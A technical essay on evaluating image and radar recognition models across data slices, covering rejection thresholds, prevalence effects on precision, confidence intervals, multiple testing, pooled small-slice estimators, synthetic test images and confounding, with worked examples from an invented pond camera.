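Srinivas (2013), in *Discriminative Models for Robust Image Classification*, tested a radar recogniser separately on confusers and on clutter, and plotted recall against false-alarm rate for each. His model compared each image with ten known vehicles and rejected the image if all ten scores were below a threshold. He also described earlier tests that used the D7 bulldozer and the 2S1 howitzer as confusers. The researchers who ran those tests kept confusers and clutter out of the training data, so they were testing whether the model could reject vehicles it had no examples of.

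A rejection threshold may become less reliable as the range of lookalikes grows. *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (2024) warns, citing earlier research, that a threshold becomes less accurate as more new kinds of unknown target appear.

Many recognition models cannot reject an image. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a network to name 40 civilian vehicles in radar images and left gaps in its training data. In the hardest case, 30 vehicles had training images at the test angle, and the other ten had them only at an angle 45 degrees away. Shaya repeated the test so that every vehicle took a turn in the group of ten. The network named the ten correctly in 9.0% of their images and gave the name of one of the other 30 in 89.5%. About 98% of its mistakes therefore named a vehicle it had seen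 at that angle, compared with the 77% expected if it picked wrong names at random. Accuracy was higher, at 22.4%, when none of the 40 vehicles had training images at the test angle. Shaya suggests that the network had learned to treat the angle itself as a sign of the 30 vehicles.

The network had been trained on the ten missing vehicles at another angle, so they weren't true confusers. But it would also misname a truly unknown vehicle, because it would have to give it one of the 40 names. Shaya calls the mistakes "confident", but the published results include only the network's answers, not its confidence in them. A rejection threshold might have caught some of these mistakes.

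Detectors may also draw no box around an unknown object. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) points out that two common scores for recognising unknown objects, the area under the curve and the false-alarm rate at 95% recall, can't reveal that a detector ignored them. If the detector is supposed to flag unfamiliar vehicles for a person to inspect, the tester also has to count the vehicles without a box. This count isn't needed for a wooden duck, which the camera should ignore.

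### One threshold for all slices

When testers calculate the area under the curve slice by slice, it can also hide failures at the threshold a camera uses. Suppose another invented camera gives every image a score between 0 and 1. Images that contain a duck get scores above 0.8 by day and between 0.3 and 0.4 at night, while images without a duck always get scores below 0.2. Every image with a duck scores higher than every image without one, so the area under the curve is a perfect 1.0 in both slices. But if the threshold is 0.5, the camera finds every duck by day and none at night.

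Here a threshold of 0.25 solves the problem, because it works perfectly in both slices. But suppose that all the daytime images without a duck score 0.45 instead, perhaps because of glare on the water. The area under the curve is still 1.0 in each slice, but no single threshold works for both, because any threshold low enough to detect all the night ducks also gives a false alarm on every empty daytime scene. If the four groups of images are the same size, the area under the curve for all of them together is 0.75, because night images with a duck rank below daytime images without one. The tester could therefore see a problem in the combined score that doesn't show up in either slice's score.

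A tester should therefore report each slice's recall and false-alarm rate at the threshold the model will use, as Vinaykumar and Kamasani did when they kept their rescue detectors' thresholds fixed. *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (2026), which tests models that must name familiar objects and reject unfamiliar ones, reports scores across all thresholds as well as scores at a single threshold chosen beforehand on validation images, which are separate from the test images. A score across all thresholds, such as the area under the curve, is still useful for diagnosis. If a slice has a high area under the curve but low recall, the model can separate targets from other images there, and adjusting the threshold may be enough. If both are low, the model needs to improve.

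The two sorts of score are easy to confuse when a false-alarm rate is given at a fixed recall, such as "5% false alarms at 90% recall". To calculate this rate for a slice, the tester usually uses the slice's correct answers to find the threshold that gives 90% recall there. *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-First Adaptation* (2026), which is about identifying radio transmitters, uses different names for the false-alarm rate at a threshold reset this way and the rate at a threshold chosen earlier on data from the original receivers. Only the second rate predicts how the system will perform when installed at a new site without labelled data.

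### When slices can have separate thresholds

A model can legitimately use different thresholds in different conditions if it can tell which condition applies while it is running. The invented camera with the glare problem could read a light meter and use a threshold of 0.6 by day and 0.25 at night. It couldn't normally use a separate threshold for images with a decoy, because the tester knows about the decoy only from a log or from looking at the picture. A camera that could recognise decoys by itself wouldn't need the second threshold. (An owner who puts out decoys could enter their positions in the camera's settings, and then the information would be available.)

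The rule for switching thresholds is now part of the system, so the test has to cover it too. If a lamp shines on the meter at night, the camera will use its daytime threshold and miss every duck. During the test, the tester should set the threshold from the meter reading, even if a person has tagged the images more accurately. The thresholds should come from validation images, since thresholds fitted to the test images will look better than they are.

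The angle from which a radar image was taken is usually known. Shaya proposes using it to calculate, for each vehicle the network might predict, how far the image's angle is from the nearest angle in that vehicle's training images. If the gap is large, the system would pass the image to an analyst. Shaya didn't test this rule, but it uses only information the system already has.

Laroca and colleagues rejected another rule partly because it suits a competition better than live use. A team in an earlier Drone-vs-Bird challenge estimated how many drones were in each video and kept only that many of the highest-confidence boxes in each frame. This may work well on a short, finished video, but the number of drones over an airport can change at any moment.

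### How prevalence changes precision

Even with a fixed threshold, precision can differ greatly between two slices in which the model behaves identically. If *v* is the prevalence, the share of images that contain the target, then

precision = (*v* × recall) / (*v* × recall + (1 − *v*) × false-alarm rate)

The table applies this to 1,000 images from an invented camera with a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%.

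| Prevalence | Ducks found | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 320 | 60 | 84% | 86% |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 47% | 89% |
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% | 90% |

As ducks become rarer, the camera's false reports come to outnumber its true ones, even though its accuracy rises slightly. Someone who compared precision between a busy summer slice and a quiet winter slice might wrongly conclude that cold weather had made the camera perform worse.

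Two recent drone studies could be misread this way. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) and *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) both measure false alarms by the false discovery rate, which is the share of detections that are wrong, or 1 minus precision. For the camera in the table, this rate would be 16%, 53% and 93%. The thermal study also compares performance between types of background. If drones were common against the sky and rare against buildings, the false discovery rate would be higher against buildings even with the same number of false alarms per image.

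Precision measures how far an operator can trust a report. To compare it fairly across slices, a tester can calculate it from each slice's recall and false-alarm rate, using the same prevalence for every slice, ideally the one expected in use.

The false-alarm rate also depends on how common decoys are. In the pond camera's night images, the rate is 3% without a decoy and 100% with one. Only 60 of the 600 images without a live duck show a decoy, so the overall rate is 13%. If half of those 600 images showed a decoy, the overall rate would be 52%, which is another reason to report the two rates separately.

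### Detector scores when a slice lacks some classes

Mean average precision, the usual overall score for a detector, is the mean of its average precision on each class of object. It isn't comparable between slices that contain different classes. Suppose a detector looks for ducks, geese and herons. By day, its average precision is 0.90 for ducks, 0.50 for geese and 0.40 for herons, so the mean is 0.60. The night images contain only ducks, and average precision for ducks falls to 0.70. If the tester leaves out the missing classes, the mean at night is also 0.70, and the detector seems to have improved. If the tester counts them as zero, the mean is 0.23, which greatly exaggerates the decline. Comparing only the scores for ducks correctly shows a fall from 0.90 to 0.70.

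Leaving out a class also hides mistakes. If the detector reports geese all night when there are none, those false alarms affect only the goose score, which the tester has dropped. In a slice that shows only decoys, average precision is undefined for every class because there are no real targets, so recall can't be calculated. The tester should instead measure false alarms per image and, where the decoys have labels, the share of them that the detector marks as targets.

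Missing classes can distort a classifier's accuracy as well. Shaya tested a network on vehicles in scenes absent from its training data, and it scored 23.9% at a factory and 20.0% in woodland. The woodland images show only 11 of the 40 vehicles, and guessing among those 11 would get 9.1% right, compared with 2.5% for all 40. As a check, Shaya trained another network that was given only the vehicle's position in each image. It scored 4.1% at the factory and 9.0% in woodland. The woodland slice was evidently easier to score on without recognising anything, so the gap between 23.9% and 20.0% probably understates how much worse the first network was at recognising vehicles in woodland.

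Slices can also differ in the size of the objects they contain. *Beyond Clear Skies* scores small, medium and large drones separately because the mix of sizes varies between its datasets. It measures each drone after shrinking the image to the detector's input size of 640 by 640 pixels. This matters because two drones of equal size in the original files can reach the detector at very different sizes. Laroca and colleagues found that distant drones in high-resolution video almost disappeared when they reduced the frames to 640 pixels.

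## How many images does a slice need?

Scoring recall, false alarms and each type of decoy separately leaves fewer images for each score. The invented pond camera's test set has 10,000 images, but only 100 show a decoy at night, and only 40 of those also show a live duck. Whether that is enough depends on how precise an answer the tester needs, how alike the images are and how many other slices the tester looks at.

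### The range around a score

The camera was right on 40 of the 100 night images that contained a decoy. Another 100 images from the same conditions would probably give a slightly different score, such as 37% or 44%. A 95% confidence interval is a range that allows for this variation. If testers repeated the test many times with new images and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true accuracy in that slice.

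The simplest formula for a 95% confidence interval takes the measured accuracy *p̂* and adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), where *n* is the number of images. It works badly for small slices and for scores near 0% or 100%. If a model gets seven of seven images right, the formula gives a range from 100% to 100%, even though seven images are too few to be certain of the model's accuracy.

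The statistician Edwin Wilson proposed a better interval in 1927. It includes every possible true accuracy *p* for which the measured score is within 1.96 standard deviations of *p*, with the standard deviation calculated from *p* instead of from the measured score. Solving for *p* gives the two ends of the interval:

(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* = 1.96

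If a model gets 40 of 100 images right, the interval for its accuracy is 31% to 50%. If it gets seven of seven right, the interval is 65% to 100%, so it could still be wrong on about a third of such images in the long run.

The validation split of BDD100K, a driving dataset, has only seven foggy night images out of 10,000, according to the tag counts in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (Becker, Weiss and Hübner, 2026). Combinatorial coverage would still count the combination of fog and night as covered.

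The table shows how Wilson's interval narrows for a model that gets 90% of a slice right.

| Images | Right | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 60% to 98% |
| 100 | 90 | 83% to 94% |
| 200 | 180 | 85% to 93% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 88% to 92% |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many images. Claims of very high accuracy require especially large slices. A slice needs 381 images with no mistakes to put the lower end of the interval at 99%.

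The *n* in the formula is the number of images used to compute the score. Recall at night with a decoy depends only on the 40 images that show a duck. If the camera found the duck in 20 of them, its recall would be between 35% and 65%.

The smaller slice usually causes most of the uncertainty in a gap between two slices. The camera is right on 90% of 900 night images without a decoy, so the gap is 50 points, give or take about 10. Adding a million more images without a decoy would leave that margin almost unchanged.

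### Minimum sizes in a study of driving images

Becker and colleagues set minimum slice sizes when they studied how a detector's precision, recall and false alarms change with conditions. They divided BDD100K into six slices by time of day (day or night) and location (city street, highway or residential area). For vehicles, each slice needed at least 200 images and 1,000 vehicles. For people, a test slice needed at least 200 images and 500 people.

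All six slices had enough vehicles, but three had too few people.

| Slice | Test images | People | Large enough? | Difference between curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City, day | 3,067 | 8,817 | yes | 0.008 |
| City, night | 2,582 | 2,813 | yes | 0.010 |
| Residential, day | 862 | 612 | yes | 0.017 |
| Highway, day | 1,290 | 375 | no | 0.030 |
| Highway, night | 1,007 | 94 | no | 0.086 |
| Residential, night | 279 | 55 | no | 0.058 |

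The last column compares performance curves from two sets of images of the same slice, so a large difference mostly reflects noise. The highway at night has more images than the residential area by day, but its curve is about five times less stable, because few people walk along a highway at night. Someone who checked only the number of images would have accepted all six slices.

Becker and colleagues fixed these minimums before they counted any people, so they couldn't have chosen them to keep or drop a particular slice. But they didn't derive them from a required precision, and the minimums aren't a general standard. If the people were independent, a slice with 500 people would give recall to within about 4 percentage points. A tester who needs recall to within 1 point could need nearly 10,000.

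In the same study, Becker and colleagues used another method to judge whether a gap exceeds the noise. They measured how far apart a detector's curves were in different weather and light, then compared these distances with the largest difference between two samples from the same slice, which was 0.44. Clear nights were 1.88 from clear days, far above the noise. Overcast, snowy and rainy days were 0.41, 0.42 and 0.50 from clear days, so there is little reason to think that daytime weather changed this detector's performance on vehicles. The distance for fog was 1.53, but Becker and colleagues treated it as descriptive because they had so few foggy images.

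### When images are not independent

Wilson's formula assumes that the result on one image doesn't help to predict the result on another. This is often untrue of camera images. When a camera takes ten frames of a duck in quick succession, the light is the same in each, and a model that misses the duck in one frame will probably miss it in the next.

Suppose each burst has *m* frames, and the correlation between the results on two frames of one burst is *ρ*. The variance of the average score is then larger than it would be for independent images by a factor called the design effect:

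design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

The formula comes from the variance of the sum of the results in one burst. If each result has variance *σ*², the *m* results contribute *mσ*², and each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs of frames adds *ρσ*². Independent frames would give a variance of *mσ*², and dividing the total by this value leaves 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

If the pond camera's 100 night images with a decoy came from ten bursts of ten, and images in the same burst had a correlation of 0.5, the design effect would be 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 100 images would give as much information as 100/5.5, or about 18, independent images. The interval for the camera's 40% accuracy would widen from 31–50% to 21–62%.

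Taking longer bursts would hardly help. A thousand frames from the same ten bursts would be worth fewer than 20 independent images, and adding more frames could never raise that above 20. A hundred frames from 50 bursts of two would be worth about 67 independent images. A tester with a fixed labelling budget should therefore spread the images over as many occasions as possible.

The tester has to estimate the correlation, which is difficult with only a few bursts. The bootstrap avoids this step. It draws whole bursts at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until it has as many bursts as the original set, then recalculates the score. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. Because frames from one burst always stay together, the interval reflects their similarity.

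Becker and colleagues used this method on BDD100K, although every image there comes from a different video. They noticed that groups of up to 48 images share the first part of their filenames, and treated each group as one unit in case its images were related. The 2,582 city night images in the test set form 1,738 groups.

Ignoring dependence can also create a false finding about a combined slice. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the errors of five commercial speech recognition systems on 4,282 recordings from only 105 speakers. When they treated the recordings as independent, they found an interaction between race and gender, meaning that the combined groups' error rates differed from what the separate effects would predict. When they averaged each speaker's recordings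 first, the separate effects remained, but there was no longer good evidence of an interaction. They note that one might still exist, since 105 speakers may be too few to detect it.

### Testing many slices at once

Even with independent images, a tester who examines many slices will find some that look weak by chance. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 90% on each of 20 slices that share no images. The tester compares each slice with 90% and calls it different if a gap that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. The chance of no false findings is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the chance of at least one is 64%.

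The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 slices, a slice counts as different only if its *p*-value, the probability of a gap at least that large when there is no real difference, is at most 0.25%. The chance of even one false finding is then at most 5%, because the chance that at least one of several things happens can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, and 20 × 0.25% = 5%. This limit therefore holds even when slices overlap, as "night" and "night with a decoy" do.

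However, the correction also makes real failures harder to detect. If one slice of 100 images had a true accuracy of 80%, an uncorrected test would detect the difference about four times in five. With the Bonferroni correction for 20 slices, the test would detect it only about half the time.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, published in 1995, is less strict. With 20 slices, the tester sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 1/20 of 5%, the next with 2/20 of 5%, and so on. The tester then finds the last *p*-value that is no larger than its limit, and accepts that slice and every slice before it in the list. Here are the five smallest *p*-values from an invented test of 20 slices; the other 15 are all above 5%.

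| Rank | *p*-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| 3 | 0.70% | 0.25% | 0.75% |
| 4 | 2.00% | 0.25% | 1.00% |
| 5 | 4.00% | 0.25% | 1.25% |

Without a correction, all five slices would count as different. Only one does under Bonferroni, and three do under Benjamini–Hochberg. The slice at rank 2 is one of the three even though its p-value is above its own limit, because the p-value at rank 3 is below its limit.

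Benjamini–Hochberg guarantees that, averaged over many uses, no more than 5% of the accepted findings are false. It allows a larger chance of at least one false finding than Bonferroni does. The guarantee requires the tests to be independent or to depend on each other in certain ways, usually by tending to err in the same direction. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a tester who wants a list of slices to investigate, since one false lead in twenty wastes little effort. Bonferroni is a better choice before publishing a claim that the model fails in a particular condition.

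A model may still perform poorly on slices that fall short of either limit. Herlihy and colleagues also tested a model that predicts which diabetes patients will return to hospital, and found no detectable variation among 32 patient groups in the share of returning patients it missed. They concluded that the groups were too small to show whether the model performed equally well for all of them.

### Why the worst slice looks worse than it is

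Correcting *p*-values doesn't solve a related problem with worst-slice accuracy. Suppose the same 20 slices each have 100 images and a true accuracy of 90%. Measured scores vary by about 3 points either way, and the tester picks the lowest. That score will average about 84%, although no slice has a true accuracy below 90%.

The bias grows with the number of slices. With five slices, the expected lowest score is between 86% and 87%, and with 100 slices it is about 82%. The same model will therefore seem less robust if its developer reports the worst of 100 slices instead of the worst of five. Automatic searches over many groups can make the bias much larger. If the slices differ in size, the smallest ones tend to have both the lowest and the highest scores.

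The remedy is to choose the slice using one set of images and measure it again on new ones. In this example, the second score would average 90%, because the chance errors that made the slice look worst don't carry over. The tester should report the second score alone, because combining the 100 old images with 100 new ones would give an average of about 87%, which still includes half the bias.

Only the chosen slice needs fresh images, so retesting it may take much less work than repeating the whole test. If no more images are available, the tester can set aside half of the test set before looking at any scores, though this makes the slices in both halves smaller. The invented pond camera's score of 40% at night with a decoy is far too low for selection to explain, but a new set of images would still give a more reliable estimate.

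### Borrowing strength from other slices

When new images are too expensive, a tester can use results from other slices to improve the estimate for a small one. If a model scores about 90% everywhere else and gets two of four images right in a small slice, its true accuracy there is probably higher than 50%. The simplest estimators pull each slice's score towards the average:

pooled estimate = average + *τ*²/(*τ*² + *σ*²/*n*) × (slice score − average)

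Here *τ*² is the variance of true accuracy between slices, and *σ*²/*n* is the variance that chance adds to the score of a slice with *n* images. Because *σ*²/*n* shrinks as *n* grows, the estimate is close to the average for a small slice and close to the slice's own score for a large one.

Structured regression, the method of Herlihy and colleagues, also uses the tags that slices have in common. It has four steps:

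1. Calculate the ordinary score for each slice, and estimate how much chance affects it. Herlihy and colleagues estimate a single *σ*² from all the slices together, because an estimate from a few images is itself unreliable.
2. Describe each slice by its tags. Night with a decoy would have one marker for "night", one for "decoy" and one for the exact combination. The tester can add other facts about the slice, such as the average size of the ducks.
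3. Predict every slice's score as a baseline plus an effect for each marker. Choose the effects that minimise the squared prediction errors, with more weight on large slices, plus a penalty *λ* times the total size of the effects.
4. Choose *λ* by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the effects on nine-tenths of the data and checks them on the rest.

If *λ* is zero, the marker for each exact combination can reproduce the ordinary scores. If *λ* is very large, every slice gets the same estimate. Values in between keep the effects with good evidence and shrink the others, many of them to zero.

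Herlihy and colleagues tested this on the diabetes model, using 73,988 hospital admissions. They treated the scores on the full set as the truth, then repeatedly drew test sets of 5,000 and estimated scores for 32 combinations of race, age and sex. Nearly half of these groups had fewer than 25 people. Structured regression was substantially more accurate than the ordinary scores, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true score about as often as they should. Simpler methods that only pull scores towards an average were about as accurate, so most of the gain seems to come from this adjustment. Structured regression has the advantage that it can use extra information about the slices and has established methods for calculating confidence intervals.

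Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024), in *SureMap*, start from a similar idea but replace the penalty with a statistical model of how slices differ. They treat the true score of a slice such as night with a decoy as a sum:

true score = shared level + effect of night + effect of a decoy + extra effect of the combination

Each kind of effect comes from a normal distribution centred on zero, and the spread of that distribution says how large such effects tend to be. With two tags there are four spreads to estimate, and with three tags there are eight. SureMap proceeds as follows:

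1. Calculate the ordinary scores and the variance due to chance, as in structured regression.
2. For any given set of spreads, calculate the most probable true scores. Each is a compromise between the slice's own score and the scores of slices that share its tags.
3. Choose the spreads with the smallest expected error, using a formula called Stein's unbiased risk estimate. The formula combines how far the estimates are from the measured scores with how strongly they react to small changes in those scores. It estimates the error without knowing the truth, so the tester doesn't have to hold any data back.

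On the diabetes records and a set of census records, SureMap was more accurate than the other methods compared, including structured regression, with the largest gains on small groups. On speech recordings, it did about as well as a simpler method.

SureMap's estimates improve further when several organisations test the same model on their own data and share summary scores. Khodak and colleagues tried this with a model that predicts income, treating 50 American states and territories as separate organisations. With a tenth of the data, using the other states' results halved the estimation error in a typical state, though it increased the error in two of the fifty. On speech recordings divided into 20 groups, sharing reduced the error by a factor of 2 to 3.5 in every group. Owners of the same model of pond camera at other ponds could share their scores for night images with a decoy. If the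 camera failed on such images at every pond, pooling the scores would make the failure easier to see at a pond with only a few of them.

Neither study used images, so the size of these gains for image slices is unknown. Khodak and colleagues left out groups with fewer than 40 records in the full data because they couldn't establish those groups' true scores, so the results don't cover the rarest combinations.

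Pooling can also hide the failure the tester is looking for. Suppose the average accuracy is 90%, true accuracy typically varies by 5 points between slices, and the camera is right on 4 of 10 night images with a decoy. The simple formula raises the estimate from 40% to 79%. If the camera is right on 40 of 100, the estimate is still 53%. If the true accuracy is 40%, the ordinary score is closer in both cases.

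Using tags doesn't remove this danger. The camera scores 98% by day without a decoy, and either darkness or a decoy alone lowers this to 90%. Adding the two effects predicts 82% for night with a decoy. Structured regression and SureMap can both represent an extra effect of the combination, but a small slice provides little evidence for one, so the estimate will move towards 82%. Both methods are most accurate when combinations behave as expected from the single tags, but testers often examine combined slices because they may not. In the census data, single tags seem to have been enough, since allowing for effects of pairs of tags made SureMap slightly worse when it used one state's data at a time.

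In the speech data, Herlihy and colleagues found that structured regression consistently moved the highest and lowest group error rates towards the average. Khodak and colleagues warn that SureMap is "biased towards less disparity" and say it is extremely important to check confidence intervals too. A tester should also publish the ordinary score and the number of images next to each pooled estimate. If the two scores are far apart, it is worth spending money on more images for that slice.

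### Can synthetic images fill a small slice?

Synthetic images might provide the missing data at little expense. In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues (2023) trained a generator on a test set and used its output to evaluate models on small groups. The generator can learn patterns from the whole test set and apply them to a group with few examples, much as pooling does, but it adds no new information. Their data were mainly tables. Generating images is harder because the generator has to reproduce how darkness changes a picture and how it affects the model.

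Hashemi, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation*, turned day images into night images and compared them with real night images. They used two tasks: deciding whether a wildlife camera image shows an animal, and detecting objects in BDD100K. For each dataset, they trained a generator on real day and night images so that it could darken a scene without moving anything in it. They then tested two models per task, one trained only on day images and the other on both day and night images. None of these models had trained on generated images.

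The wildlife scores are F1 (precision and recall combined), and the driving scores are average precision. For the last column, Hashemi and colleagues deliberately swapped the two generators.

| Task and training images | Real day | Generated night | Real night | Wrong generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife, day only | 0.711 | 0.100 | 0.073 | 0.282 |
| Wildlife, day and night | 0.694 | 0.452 | 0.445 | 0.341 |
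| Driving, day only | 0.526 | 0.372 | 0.354 | 0.366 |
| Driving, day and night | 0.517 | 0.411 | 0.411 | 0.409 |

With the right generator, all four scores were within 0.03 of those on real night images. On a wildlife test set with only 100 night images out of 964, the model trained only on day images scored slightly higher than the model trained on both day and night images, 0.705 to 0.694. After Hashemi and colleagues added generated night images, the model trained on both led by 0.642 to 0.591, close to the result with more real night images (0.645 to 0.603). The ranking also reversed on the driving images.

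Results from the wrong generator show how much this depends on realism. Night images from the wildlife cameras are mostly grey infrared pictures, while those in BDD100K are dark colour photographs. Wildlife images from the driving generator made the day-only model look almost four times as good as it was. But on the driving images, scores from the wrong generator matched the real scores about as closely as those from the right one, so a close match between scores does not prove that generated images resemble real ones.

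Hashemi and colleagues also needed real night images to train the generators. A tester who has such images could label some and use them directly, which would avoid the question of whether generated images are realistic. Generated images are more useful when unlabelled night images are plentiful but labels are expensive, because each altered image keeps the labels of the original. But it also keeps the original's contents, so a wildlife image turned from day to night still shows an animal that was active by day. It is therefore of little use for testing a model on species that come out only after dark.

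Simulating a camera's physics removes the need for a trained generator. Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026) did this in *Making the Discrete Continuous* using raw images, which record the sensor's measurements before any processing. They converted each pixel to the number of electrons the light had released, randomly reduced that number as dimmer light would, and converted the result back to an image. Unlike simple darkening, this reproduces the grain of a real dark photograph.

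To check the method, Pais and colleagues matched people in bright scenes with people of similar size in real dark scenes, then darkened the bright ones to the same level. Over three repetitions with 500 pairs each, a detector's average precision was 0.31 on the synthetic images and 0.30 on the real ones. Simple darkening gave 0.33. The agreement was weaker when boxes had to fit more closely. With a required overlap of at least 75%, the scores were 0.29 on the synthetic images and 0.24 on the real ones. They suggest that people may have drawn less accurate boxes on the real dark images, lowering those scores, but they didn't test this. Four of the six researchers work at Dotphoton, an imaging company, so an independent replication would be useful.

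They then used the method to measure performance at light levels for which real images were scarce. On real images, the detector scored about the same at every level, between 0.28 and 0.35. On synthetic images of 500 people, its score fell from 0.30 in good light to 0.10 at about 14 electrons per pixel and to zero at about 3. The test on real images had grouped everything from 3 to 34 electrons per pixel into one slice, which could hide a failure at the lowest light levels.

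However, much of the apparent failure came from a camera setting. Pais and colleagues had left the gain, which brightens the recorded image, at its daytime value, whereas real cameras usually raise it in the dark. When the simulation raised it too, the score at 3 electrons was 0.20 instead of zero. Darkness still made the detector worse, but labelling the synthetic slice with fixed gain simply "very dark" would greatly exaggerate the effect, because that slice represents a badly adjusted camera.

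The number of synthetic images also overstates how much evidence they provide. Pais and colleagues made 27 versions of each person, but they still had only 500 people, and versions of one photograph resemble each other like frames from a burst. Showing the same people at every light level makes comparisons between levels fairer, but it doesn't make the detector's average score on people in general more certain. Any mistake in the simulation also affects every image, so producing more images can't average it away.

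Both studies could check their synthetic images because they had hundreds of real dark ones. BDD100K's validation split has only seven real images of foggy nights. If a model got 70% of the synthetic images right and all seven of the real ones, the difference could still be due to chance, so a tester couldn't tell whether the synthetic fog was realistic or much too thick.

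## Does a gap between two slices show that the condition caused it?

When a table of slices shows that a model does worse on night images, darkness may not be the cause, because night images may differ from day images in other ways. Suppose the owner of the invented pond camera retrains it and tests it on a second invented collection of 1,000 day images and 1,000 night images.

| | Accuracy without a decoy | Accuracy with a decoy | Share of images with a decoy | Accuracy on all images |
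|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 98% | 90% | 10% | 97.2% |
| Night | 96% | 88% | 80% | 89.6% |

Overall, the camera's accuracy is 7.6 points lower at night than during the day. But darkness itself lowers accuracy by only 2 points, whether or not a decoy is present. The other 5.6 points come from the decoys, which lower accuracy by 8 points at any hour and are much more common in the night images.

This is confounding, in which a tester mistakes the effect of one condition for the effect of another that occurs with it. It also distorts the decoy gap. Across all 2,000 images, the camera is right on 97.6% of images without a decoy and 88.2% of those with one. The gap is 9.4 points instead of 8 because most of the decoy images are also dark.

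The raw 89.6% estimates how often the camera will be right at night if decoys stay as common as they are now. Improving the camera requires knowing what causes the gap. A floodlight that made night images as easy as day images would raise night accuracy by only 2 points, while removing enough decoys to match the daytime share would raise it by 5.6 points.

Something similar may explain a gap between men and women in models that diagnose disease from chest X-rays. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found evidence against biological differences as the main cause. Its results suggest that the models had learned to use chest drains as a cue for a collapsed lung, and that drains were not equally common in men and women. This explanation is still tentative, partly because studies of the same X-rays disagree about how many patients with a collapsed lung had a drain. If it is right, the remedy is to stop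 the models from relying on drains. Forcing equal scores for men and women often just lowers the better score.

### Giving both slices the same mix

Standardisation removes the effect of a known confounder by giving both slices the same mix of it. The tester chooses a reference mix, such as half the images with a decoy and half without, and reweights each slice's accuracy to match it, the same way as for a deployment mix. The retrained camera's standardised accuracy is 94% by day and 92% at night. In a Simpson's reversal, standardising changes which slice scores higher.

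The retrained camera's standardised gap is 2 points whatever share of the images shows a decoy, because darkness lowers performance by the same amount with and without one. In the pond camera's original results, however, darkness lowered performance by 8 points without a decoy and 50 points with one. The standardised gap was therefore 12.2 points if 10% of the images showed a decoy and 41.6 points if 80% did. In such a case, darkness has no single effect, and the tester should report the gaps with and without a decoy separately.

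Testers can also standardise by the correct answer, which removes the effect of differences in prevalence. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, tested a classifier that looks for enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. It was right for 91% of patients aged 60 or under and 84% of older patients. Recall was 51% for the younger group and 45% for the older group, and the false-alarm rates were 5% and 8%. If 15% of the patients in each group had an enlarged heart, these rates would give accuracies of about 88% and 85%. So roughly half of the 7-point gap seems to arise because enlarged hearts are more common in older patients. The model still does somewhat worse on older patients, but age may be correlated with other conditions, such as how the X-ray was taken.

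### Where standardisation fails

Standardisation needs images of every combination that has a share in the reference mix. If the collection had no night images without a decoy and no day images with one, the tester would have only two scores, 98% by day without a decoy and 88% at night with one. Darkness might account for 2 of the 10 points and the decoy for 8, or the reverse, and the scores would be the same. *Assessing Sample Quality in Conditional Generation under Compositional Shift* (2026) proves that when four two-valued attributes always change together, the data determine only their combined effect, even if the separate effects add up. The paper is about models that generate images, but the proof applies equally to test scores.

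Rare combinations also make the result less reliable, as with any reweighting. If only 20 night images had no decoy, they would carry 90% of the weight in a night score standardised to the daytime mix.

Testers can standardise only by conditions they have recorded. If the owner used an older camera at night and nobody recorded this, the remaining 2 points might be due to the camera instead of the darkness. Testers also shouldn't standardise by differences that the condition itself causes. For example, cameras often use longer exposures in the dark, which blur anything that moves. Standardising by blur would remove part of the effect of darkness from the measured gap.

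### Two older cases

For *FOCUS*, Kattakinda and Feizi (2022) collected about 21,000 photographs of ten kinds of object, such as ships, cats and frogs, by adding phrases like "at night" or "in fog" to web searches. Paid annotators then tagged the time of day, the weather and the surroundings. Kattakinda and Feizi tested eight image classifiers, all now old. Accuracy was 0 to 12 points lower at night, 17 to 23 points lower in rain, snow or fog, and 15 to 20 points lower in places where the object is rarely found, such as a ship on grass.

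For some kinds of object, however, the classifiers did better at night than by day. Kattakinda and Feizi suggested that this was because most of the bad weather in the photographs occurred by day, and might have lowered daytime accuracy by more than darkness lowered accuracy at night. Their counts don't fit this explanation, because the effect of weather on a slice's accuracy depends on the share of its photographs with bad weather. Only 64 of the 986 bad-weather photographs are in the night group, but that group has only 862 photographs, so bad weather affects 7% of it, compared with about 5% of the rest. Overall, the weather should have made night look slightly harder.

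The explanation could still be right for some objects, but the effect would probably be small. Even if all the bad weather had occurred by day, it would affect only about a tenth of the daytime photographs of cars, and a smaller share for every other object. If bad weather lowers accuracy by 20 points on the photographs it affects, daytime accuracy for cars would fall by only about 2 points. Chance may explain more, since half of the ten objects have 60 night photographs or fewer.

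Weather and surroundings are more strongly linked in these photographs. About half of those with bad weather also show the object in an unusual place, compared with a quarter of the others. If an unusual place lowers performance by about 20 points, the larger share of unusual places in bad weather would alone account for about 5 points of the weather gap.

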